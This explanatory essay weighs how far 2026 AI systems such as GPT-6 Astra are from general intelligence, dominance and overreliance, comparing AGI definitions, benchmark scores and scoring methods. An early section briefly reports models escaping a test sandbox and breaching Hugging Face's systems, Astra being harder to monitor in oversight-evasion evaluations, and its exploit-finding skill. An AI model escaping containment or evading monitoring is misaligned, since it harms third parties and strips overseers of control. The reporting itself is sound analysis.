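# How far current AI systems are from human-level general intelligence, dominance and overreliance

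## What is being claimed, and what "distance" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people, which tasks and how reliably. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s, when the field was struggling, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines used the term to describe their goal. AGI is now a stated goal of several large companies, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work.

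A common view holds that today's AI is nowhere near human-level general intelligence, nowhere near dominating people and not yet something we rely on too much, and that we should therefore see it as augmenting human abilities and not as replacing them. That view contains four claims:

1. Current AI is far from general intelligence.
2. Current AI is far from dominance, that is, from getting its way against human resistance or holding decisions that people can no longer take back.
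3. People are far from overreliance, that is, from accepting or depending on AI output where their own judgement, or a check, would have given a better result.
4. People should frame AI as augmentation (it raises what a person can do, or the value of that person's work) and not as replacement (it does the task in the person's place).

The claim about general intelligence concerns what machines can do, the claim about dominance concerns power, and the claim about overreliance concerns users' habits. The claim about augmentation is a recommendation, and the "therefore" in front of it presents it as a conclusion from the earlier claims, which requires considerable argument.

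### Why the claims come apart

People tend to make these claims in one breath, as if a single gap between machine and human settled all of them. It doesn't.

If all errors are equally bad, a person overrelies on an AI system when they adopt its answer to a kind of question they are more likely to get right alone, or when they skip an easy check that would have caught a mistake. This can happen however inaccurate the system is. A driver who follows an out-of-date satnav down a closed road is overrelying on a machine that nobody would call intelligent. Overreliance can also persist as systems improve, because a better system deserves more trust, but its users catch fewer mistakes and so have fewer reminders to keep checking.

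Great harm doesn't require generality either, and computer security is the obvious example. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claims that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September 2026, scored 100 per cent on a test of building software exploits, and that in testing it found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. A system with only this specialised skill could still do enormous damage. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fried (2026) notes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Harm of this kind is not yet dominance, but anyone or anything that can disable the networks people depend on has some leverage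 over them, even if its abilities are narrow.

A general system could also remain under human direction. Most organisations are made up of people, who are general intelligences, working to instructions and within permissions that somebody else can withdraw. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks that AGI has arrived, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he described human oversight and control as things to maintain "forever". Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. This is a reason to doubt that the control will hold, but the idea of a general system that takes direction is still coherent.

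General intelligence, dominance and overreliance are logically independent, but they are still connected. More capable systems are probably harder to supervise, and people hand more work to systems that do it well. Evidence about general intelligence is therefore some evidence about dominance and overreliance, but it can't replace measuring either one.

The recommendation doesn't follow from the other claims, even if they are all true. Calculating machines were never close to general intelligence, but they replaced the clerks who did arithmetic for a living. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself but does it faster, so he gets more done. Astra therefore augments his work, even though its maker's president regards it as AGI. Whether a machine augments or replaces somebody depends on the task, the price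 and employers' choices as well as the machine's abilities. The word "should" also requires a premise about what is worth protecting, which we can't get from measuring machines.

### The systems in question

The systems in this debate are mostly language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a vast body of text, a stage called pre-training. Predicting the next word well in a passage on contract law or chemistry takes some knowledge of the subject. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that this is why a model trained on one narrow task ends up with an open-ended range of uses.

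Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman traces the idea to the 1950 paper in which Alan Turing imagined a "child machine" and a teacher who gives it rewards and punishments. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend.

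Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer, an agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps to reach a goal. It might fill in a form, update a customer's record, or install a program and test it. Until recently, developers had to write a separate "connector" for each program an agent was to use. Newer models can operate ordinary software without one, much as a person does. According to OpenAI figures reported by Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.

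OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores, like those of any benchmark, describe a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The harness can matter as much as the model. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves it. One can argue that the higher figure is fairer, because people also remember what they have just tried, or that the lower one is, because it puts models from different companies on the same footing.

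### The four parts of a distance

Claiming that AI is "far" from something requires a scale, a threshold on that scale (*T*), a current value (*x*) and a rate of change (*r*). The gap is *T* − *x*, and if the rate is constant, the time left is (*T* − *x*)/*r*. "Far" can refer to either the gap or the time, and people switch between the two meanings. The distinction matters because a large gap can close soon if the rate is high, while a small one may stay open for decades if *x* stops changing.

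ARC-AGI-3 has all four parts, which makes it useful for practice. The scale is the percentage score, the threshold is the human level, close to 100, and the reading on the standard harness is 62.7. For the rate, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* puts frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, at about 1 per cent some six months before Astra. That is a gain of roughly ten points a month, and at that rate the remaining 37 points would take less than four months. This estimate is hard to trust because it assumes that the last points take no more effort than the first, and with the other harness there is no gap left to close. It also covers only the distance to the top of ARC-AGI-3, and more careful arithmetic would not show how far that is from general intelligence.

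Distance is harder to define for overreliance and dominance than for general intelligence. For overreliance, one could measure the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, but it is unclear where to set the threshold. Zero is too strict, since people also wrongly defer to doctors, colleagues and printed maps. Dominance has no agreed scale, and part of what people fear is an irreversible step, in which case slow change before that step would be little comfort. Someone who says that AI is "nowhere near" dominance may be right, but has usually given only an impression of the current level, without a scale, a threshold or a rate of change.

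### The dispute of autumn 2026

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that people may one day look back on this model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman left the verdict to readers but added, "I think we're there." He had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise, but now thinks AGI came in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026).

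Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Nvidia's financial interest in OpenAI is a good reason to give his claim little weight, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. But OpenAI's official account did not use the term, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

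Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) goes further and finds no particular definition in either statement. That may be slightly harsh on Brockman, since The Next Web takes him to be relying on an OpenAI definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". But that definition doesn't include a way to check whether a given model meets it. Huang had offered a criterion in March, the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post left it out, as Roytburg (2026) observes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

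The specialists who objected did so for different reasons. Some object to how AGI is measured or defined. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much else. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to OpenAI's older definition, outperforming humans at most "economically valuable work", because what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. The ARC Prize Foundation itself said that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Specialists also disagree about whether generality is enough. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate.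 On his account, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies in effect that breadth is not enough, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

Others disagree about the threshold. In August 2025 Forrester, a consultancy, set it at a system that is effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester finds that Astra now meets this threshold, and concludes that AGI is here but "just barely competent". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry who accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", sets a much higher threshold. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like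 tests of superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the screenplay task, since very few well-educated adults could write one. But Forrester's own threshold requires effectiveness only within a specific domain, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general". People who agree about what Astra can do may therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

It is also easy to underestimate or overestimate what current systems can do. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to sit with it for three hours. The story illustrates the need for supervision, but it is one anecdote about the model before Astra. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes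 equations, which describe the flow of fluids. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Combining the achievements of several systems overstates what any one of them can do.

To gauge the rate of change, Halperin looks at real interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, so growth on the scale AI executives talk about would put those rates near 10 per cent. In September they were far below that, although Roytburg reports a climb of three to four points since 2021. Real rates are evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but investors can be wrong, and a system could match people at most cognitive tasks for some time before the effect appeared in growth.

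## Definitions of AGI and the scores they produce

A definition of AGI sets a threshold by specifying which tasks count, which people the machine has to match and how many failures it may have. Small changes in wording can move that threshold a long way. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, sets it at AI that does no worse than people on "nearly all" cognitive tasks, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and that he expects it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Walsh may well be right. One such failure would show that Astra hasn't matched all human capabilities, but it could have a few and still meet Hinton's definition.

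The earliest definitions were looser. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence more exactly, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted by Todd). This definition provides a scale of intelligence but doesn't specify how much a machine needs to count as an AGI. Most later definitions use human performance to set that threshold.

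### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Shane Legg

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard interprets this as requiring a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every action. Astra's results on office tasks are relevant to both conditions. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. But neither score measures the share of economically valuable work at which Astra outperforms humans. Calculating that share would require listing all the work in an economy, weighting each part by hours or wages, and comparing the system with the people who do the work now. Whether the share amounts to "most" might depend on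 which weighting is used.

The charter's threshold may also move as machines improve. The price of arithmetic collapsed once machines replaced the clerks who did it. If the same happens to translation or routine programming, those tasks will make up less of the total value of work just when AI has mastered them. Todd, writing a few months before Astra, reads the charter as requiring that an employer would choose an AI over a person for almost any job, and thinks AI has clearly not reached that point. That reading is stricter than the text, which requires only "most" work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object more fundamentally to economic definitions. They argue that money is a poor sign of generality, since the iPhone has generated billions of dollars and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

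Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) rates systems on generality, which is how many tasks they can do, and capability, which is how well they do them compared with people skilled at each task. In Todd's summary, a "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th, and a superintelligent one beats everybody. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how likely one is to be right.

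"Competent" is a demanding standard. An accountant may be better than half of all accountants, but she is very unlikely to also be better than half of all programmers, translators and chemists, so probably no human being is a competent AGI in this sense. The scheme's own rating for the systems of 2025 was "emerging", the level below. Todd agreed early in 2026, listing tasks at which the best models were still worse than almost everyone: organising work that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam them, and learning from experience that goes back further than about a week. He also listed simple web navigation, but Astra's computer-use scores suggest that this weakness has shrunk.

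Forrester calls Astra "just barely competent" without applying DeepMind's definition of the term. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts looked at learning, collaboration and tool building, and they concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. They did not compare Astra with the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, as DeepMind's threshold requires. A reader can therefore accept Forrester's rating and still deny that Astra is a competent AGI on DeepMind's scale.

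Legg also uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. The comparison is with ordinary people instead of specialists, so a machine that can't prove a new theorem may still qualify, but proving theorems doesn't make up for being unable to see a bathroom renovation through to the end. Minimal AGI requires less skill than "competent" AGI, but a system with gaps in ordinary abilities, like those Todd lists, doesn't meet it.

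### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

None of these definitions includes a procedure for scoring a model. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to supply one. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. They break this down using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis. They gave many different tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the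 base.

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities worth ten points each, leaving out physical abilities such as touch and movement. For each ability, they describe tasks adapted from human tests, and a grader decides how many points the system has earned. The total is the system's "AGI Score", and 100 per cent is the threshold for AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
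|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
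| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points within an ability are also divided in advance. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 scored seven, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The adaptation task is to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each guess was right.

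In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and they invite people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. The scheme is harder to game than a public benchmark because there is no answer key to memorise, but two careful graders can reach different totals. The division into ten abilities is less open to manipulation. Psychologists' theory fixes the list before anyone looks at a system's results, so a company can't declare AGI based only on the four abilities its model happens to be good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares types of AGI definition, counts fixing the list this way as a strength.

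Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable, and the choice affects the score. GPT-5 scores 66 per cent if knowledge, reading and mathematics count double, as they might at a university, but 50 per cent if working memory, memory storage and vision count double instead.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, not just someone with a degree. An ordinary graduate would probably score lower. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it has 57 per cent of an ordinary graduate's abilities, and the gap between them is likely to be smaller than 43 points.

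The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its machine scores from the same table. Astra would almost certainly do better than GPT-5. Its results on ARC-AGI-3, which also leaves the rules unstated, make it unlikely that it would score zero on adaptation. Todd expected even GPT-5.4, an earlier model than Astra, to score higher on memory when run with agent software, though he doubted that it would reach 100 per cent on every ability. These are expectations rather than measured scores, and the 57 per cent figure is for a 2025 model.

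### What an average hides

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall and zero on long-term memory storage. To get there it needs full marks in the other nine abilities:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

A system that scores 90 in every ability has the same mean but only slight weaknesses, whereas the first system forgets everything when a conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the first system to a person with amnesia.

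A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, separates the two systems. The system with 90 everywhere still gets 90, but the one with amnesia gets 0 because one of its ten scores is zero. GPT-5 also gets 0, despite an arithmetic mean of 57, because it earned no points for memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns this contrast into a proposal. He argues that abilities depend on each other, as when reasoning draws on working memory, so a serious weakness in one holds back the rest, and a measure of general intelligence ought to reflect this. His tool is the generalised mean, which contains both of the means above as special cases:

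*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. Fourati doesn't pick one value. He averages *M*(*p*) over the whole range from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence. He works from a slightly different edition of the scores, with a total of 58 for GPT-5, and gets these results:

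| Model | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The geometric mean of 16 per cent looks odd, since a product with a zero in it should be zero. To stop the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of the full score. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 per cent, and with a floor of a trillionth it would be about 4 per cent. The 16 therefore mostly reflects the choice of floor and tells us very little about GPT-5.

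The coherence average is steadier but very strict. A system with full marks in nine abilities and nothing in the tenth scores less than 40 per cent. Modest progress on the weakest ability can also raise the score sharply. Fourati considers a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage rises from 0 to 30 per cent with all else unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises only from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. This matters for forecasting because, on a measure of this kind, a single engineering advance in memory could make AI appear to have covered half the distance to AGI overnight.

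Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is near the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. He also notes that GPT-4's 7 per cent is near its score on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a unit and two near matches could easily be coincidence.

A more serious difficulty is that the zero depends on how finely we divide the mind. *A Definition of AGI* treats memory storage and memory retrieval as separate abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* treats them as one, in a list of broad abilities that comes from Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. If we merge them, GPT-5 scores 4 points out of 20 for memory, the zero disappears, and the geometric mean over nine abilities is about 54 per cent. Dividing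 more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each ability, GPT-5's auditory score falls from about 60 per cent to nearly zero, because the model got nothing for rhythm, music or the sounds within words. With enough subdivisions, any system will have a zero somewhere, and so will most people. A well-educated adult who was born deaf would score close to zero on auditory processing, and the geometric mean would wrongly put her general intelligence close to zero as well.

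Fourati is still right that the arithmetic mean hides the most important facts. The sensible response is to publish all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and to treat any single number as a rough summary.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, were all at Google DeepMind when they published a rival scheme in March 2026. It also has ten abilities, called faculties, but draws on psychology and neuroscience more widely instead of a single theory of intelligence. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning and suppressing impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others. Speed is worth a tenth of the total in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues don't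 count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it alongside the faculties.

Their procedure has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that they aren't in any model's training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

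The human sample is the main advance on earlier schemes, which in Burnell and colleagues' view lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Systems are compared with real adults rather than an imagined well-educated one, and a percentile has a clear meaning that a score of 57 lacks. Burnell and colleagues describe profiles instead of an overall average: a system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses, one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

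The middle profile is perhaps the nearest thing to a test for Legg's minimal AGI, but it is harder to achieve than it looks. Only half of the people in the sample are above the median on any one faculty, and far fewer are above it on all ten. If the faculties were statistically independent, about one person in a thousand would be. The real share is higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still well below half. A machine that narrowly missed the median on one faculty would have a "significant weakness" by this standard, as would most of the people in the sample.

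Burnell and colleagues apply the scheme to three hypothetical systems but no real ones. Some of the necessary tests were missing. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced the framework alongside a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the half of the framework's faculties with the largest gap in evaluation. The contest closed to entries in April, with results due on 1 June. New tests can fill these gaps, but every task also needs a representative human sample, and recruiting one is slow and expensive compared with running a model.

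Even with all the tests in place, the two schemes might score the same machine differently. Suppose an agent keeps notes in a file and reads them back the next day. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to measure how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, so the notes would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a missing ability, and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Their main example is a model that handles a long project by taking in all the relevant text afresh each time, which they consider inefficient and unlikely to scale to weeks of accumulated experience. This is a claim about performance, so testers could settle it by giving agents projects that last for weeks. If the agent with the notes does as well as a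 person over that period, there seems little reason to still score its memory at zero.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Both schemes apply tests or concepts from the study of people to machines. The obvious worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When someone repeats a long string of digits backwards, we conclude that she has a good working memory and expect her to do well at other tasks that require it. The test matters only because it predicts performance on those tasks, and that prediction rests on a century of testing people. Nobody has shown that it carries over to a language model, which takes in the digits as text and can refer back to them at any time, like a person with the list written down in front of her.

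GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text, the same as GPT-5, yet Hendrycks and colleagues cite its "imprecise working memory" as one reason it did badly at proofreading and at reading long documents. So it passed the test but lacked the ability. The reverse also happens. GPT-4 got no marks for recognising letters, where a typical task is to name the letter missing from "do_r", yet it got two points out of three for reading comprehension. Although this combination would be astonishing in a child, it is unsurprising in a language model because the model receives text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time. The letter test detected a quirk of the input that has little to do with reading as we normally understand it.

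Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary for an ability but not sufficient. Because they define abilities by tasks and not by datasets, graders can switch to better tests as these appear. In case a company has trained its model on the test questions, they advise rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones. They also accept that abilities work together, and say that many of their tests deliberately combine several. These are good answers to the complaint that a given test is poor, but not to the complaint that the ten abilities may be the wrong divisions for a machine. Factor analysis showed which skills tend to occur together in people, and skills may group quite differently in a system that learned from text.

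One could find out by running the same analysis on machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac (2024), among others, which found that the capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used to pre-train them. That might indicate something like general intelligence in machines, or only that bigger models learn more of everything. More data would help, but good data are scarce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a study of the general factor in AI, compiles the scores of 39 models from seven organisations on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models have results on all five of its core benchmarks, because developers stop reporting results on old tests and the early models predate the new tests. Models from the same company are also closely related, which makes the effective sample smaller.

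Burnell and colleagues instead say that their scheme measures what a system can accomplish, not how, so it doesn't matter whether a machine reasons the way people do. They list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty in any score, and ask for several tasks in different formats for each faculty, so that the oddities of one format don't decide the result. They also expect that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines. Their reply is the better one, but if a reasoning score describes only what the system did on certain reasoning tasks, we need separate evidence that it predicts performance on anything else. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this work remains to be done.

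Researchers can also design tests for machines from the start and compare the results with those of human tests. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) first adapts parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults, for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These parts cover verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning and working memory. The paper then develops a separate battery specifically for AI. If a model's profile looks similar on both, we have more reason to think it reflects the model and not the test.

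### The audit of Astra and the ten tasks

The AGI Society had no profile of Astra to go by, so a week after the launch it compared the public evidence about Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. These date back to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Others are the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers can't account for, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which checks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. The AGI Society takes the position that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, so it doesn't treat any one of them as decisive.

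The AGI Society's evidence was patchy. For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had only results from earlier GPT models. Diario TI reports that the audit distinguishes direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, estimates, and capabilities for which there is no comparable test. Astra's direct results vary widely. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a computer's command line. The AGI Society concludes that the published evidence does not yet justify the claim that Astra is AGI. This does not show that Astra lacks the untested abilities. It probably keeps most of its predecessors' abilities, because it inherits their methods and much of their training.

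The ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up at the end of 2024 avoid the problem of construct validity, because most are achievements, such as a Nobel-calibre discovery, that people value without needing a theory of intelligence. The tasks apply to any AI system, and the results discussed so far are enough to score them provisionally.

| Task | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
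| Follow a new film and answer questions about plot and motives | GPT-5 got 1 point of 4 for visual working memory, which includes questions on long videos | Untested on Astra |
| Do the same for a new novel | GPT-5 got full marks for reading comprehension | Untested on Astra |
| Write engaging short biographies without invented facts | GPT-5 got no points for avoiding invention | Untested on Astra |
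| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Partly tested |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | A favourable comment from a legal software company | Untested |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Astra's 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Untested at this length |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None | Unmet |
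| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None | Unmet |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The proposed Navier–Stokes proof from an internal OpenAI model | Claimed, under review |
| Turn any published proof into a form that software can verify | Astra's formal version of that proof | One case |

Marcus said after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, in remarks reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums. The table is consistent with that, but it also shows that his count of zero depends heavily on tests that haven't been run. The favourable comment on legal work quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is weak evidence, because it comes from Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI for lawyers, and appeared in OpenAI's own announcement. But a law firm could check a hundred of Astra's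 briefs for invented cases in a few days, and a similar effort would settle the tasks about films, novels and biographies. With these tests, half or more of the list could change status without any improvement in the models.

Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, and Forrester accuses him of helping to write one definition and then moving the debate to a harder one. The two thresholds do differ. A well-educated adult can follow a film, discuss a novel, write a short biography and learn a video game, but usually can't write a legal brief, 10,000 lines of bug-free code or a prize-winning screenplay. That adult would manage about four of the ten tasks, while Marcus and Brundage require eight.

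In their defence, they offered success on eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, which needn't make it a requirement. An Olympic marathon medal is excellent evidence that somebody can run, but most people who can run will never win one. Marcus is consistent if he means that a system that passes eight tasks is very probably an AGI and one that fails them may or may not be. But then he can't use Astra's failures on the list as evidence that it falls short of a well-educated adult, unless such an adult can do the tasks it failed.

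## Tests of learning something new

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task tells us little about a system's intelligence unless we also know how it came by the skill. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by its designers, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still be helpless at the next one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the formal apparatus, his measure is roughly an average, over a range of tasks, of

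(skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but on Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent because it needed one ten-thousandth of the experience.

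*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our intuitive notion of intelligence reduces entirely to it. That seems right. A patient would rather have a surgeon who learned slowly over thirty years than a brilliant trainee in her first week. Skill acquired from vast amounts of data can still do useful work, or harm, so a system that scores badly on Chollet's measure may matter a great deal. The measure covers only how a system copes with a situation that nobody prepared it for.

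### A puzzle and a game

Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one of the public puzzles, the inputs contain green lines on a black background, and the outputs are identical except that some black cells have turned yellow. The rule that fits every pair is that yellow fills any area the green lines enclose, even where the green cells touch only at their corners. The first pair might suggest instead that a black cell turns yellow when it has green on every side, but later pairs contain larger yellow areas in which many cells have no green neighbour.

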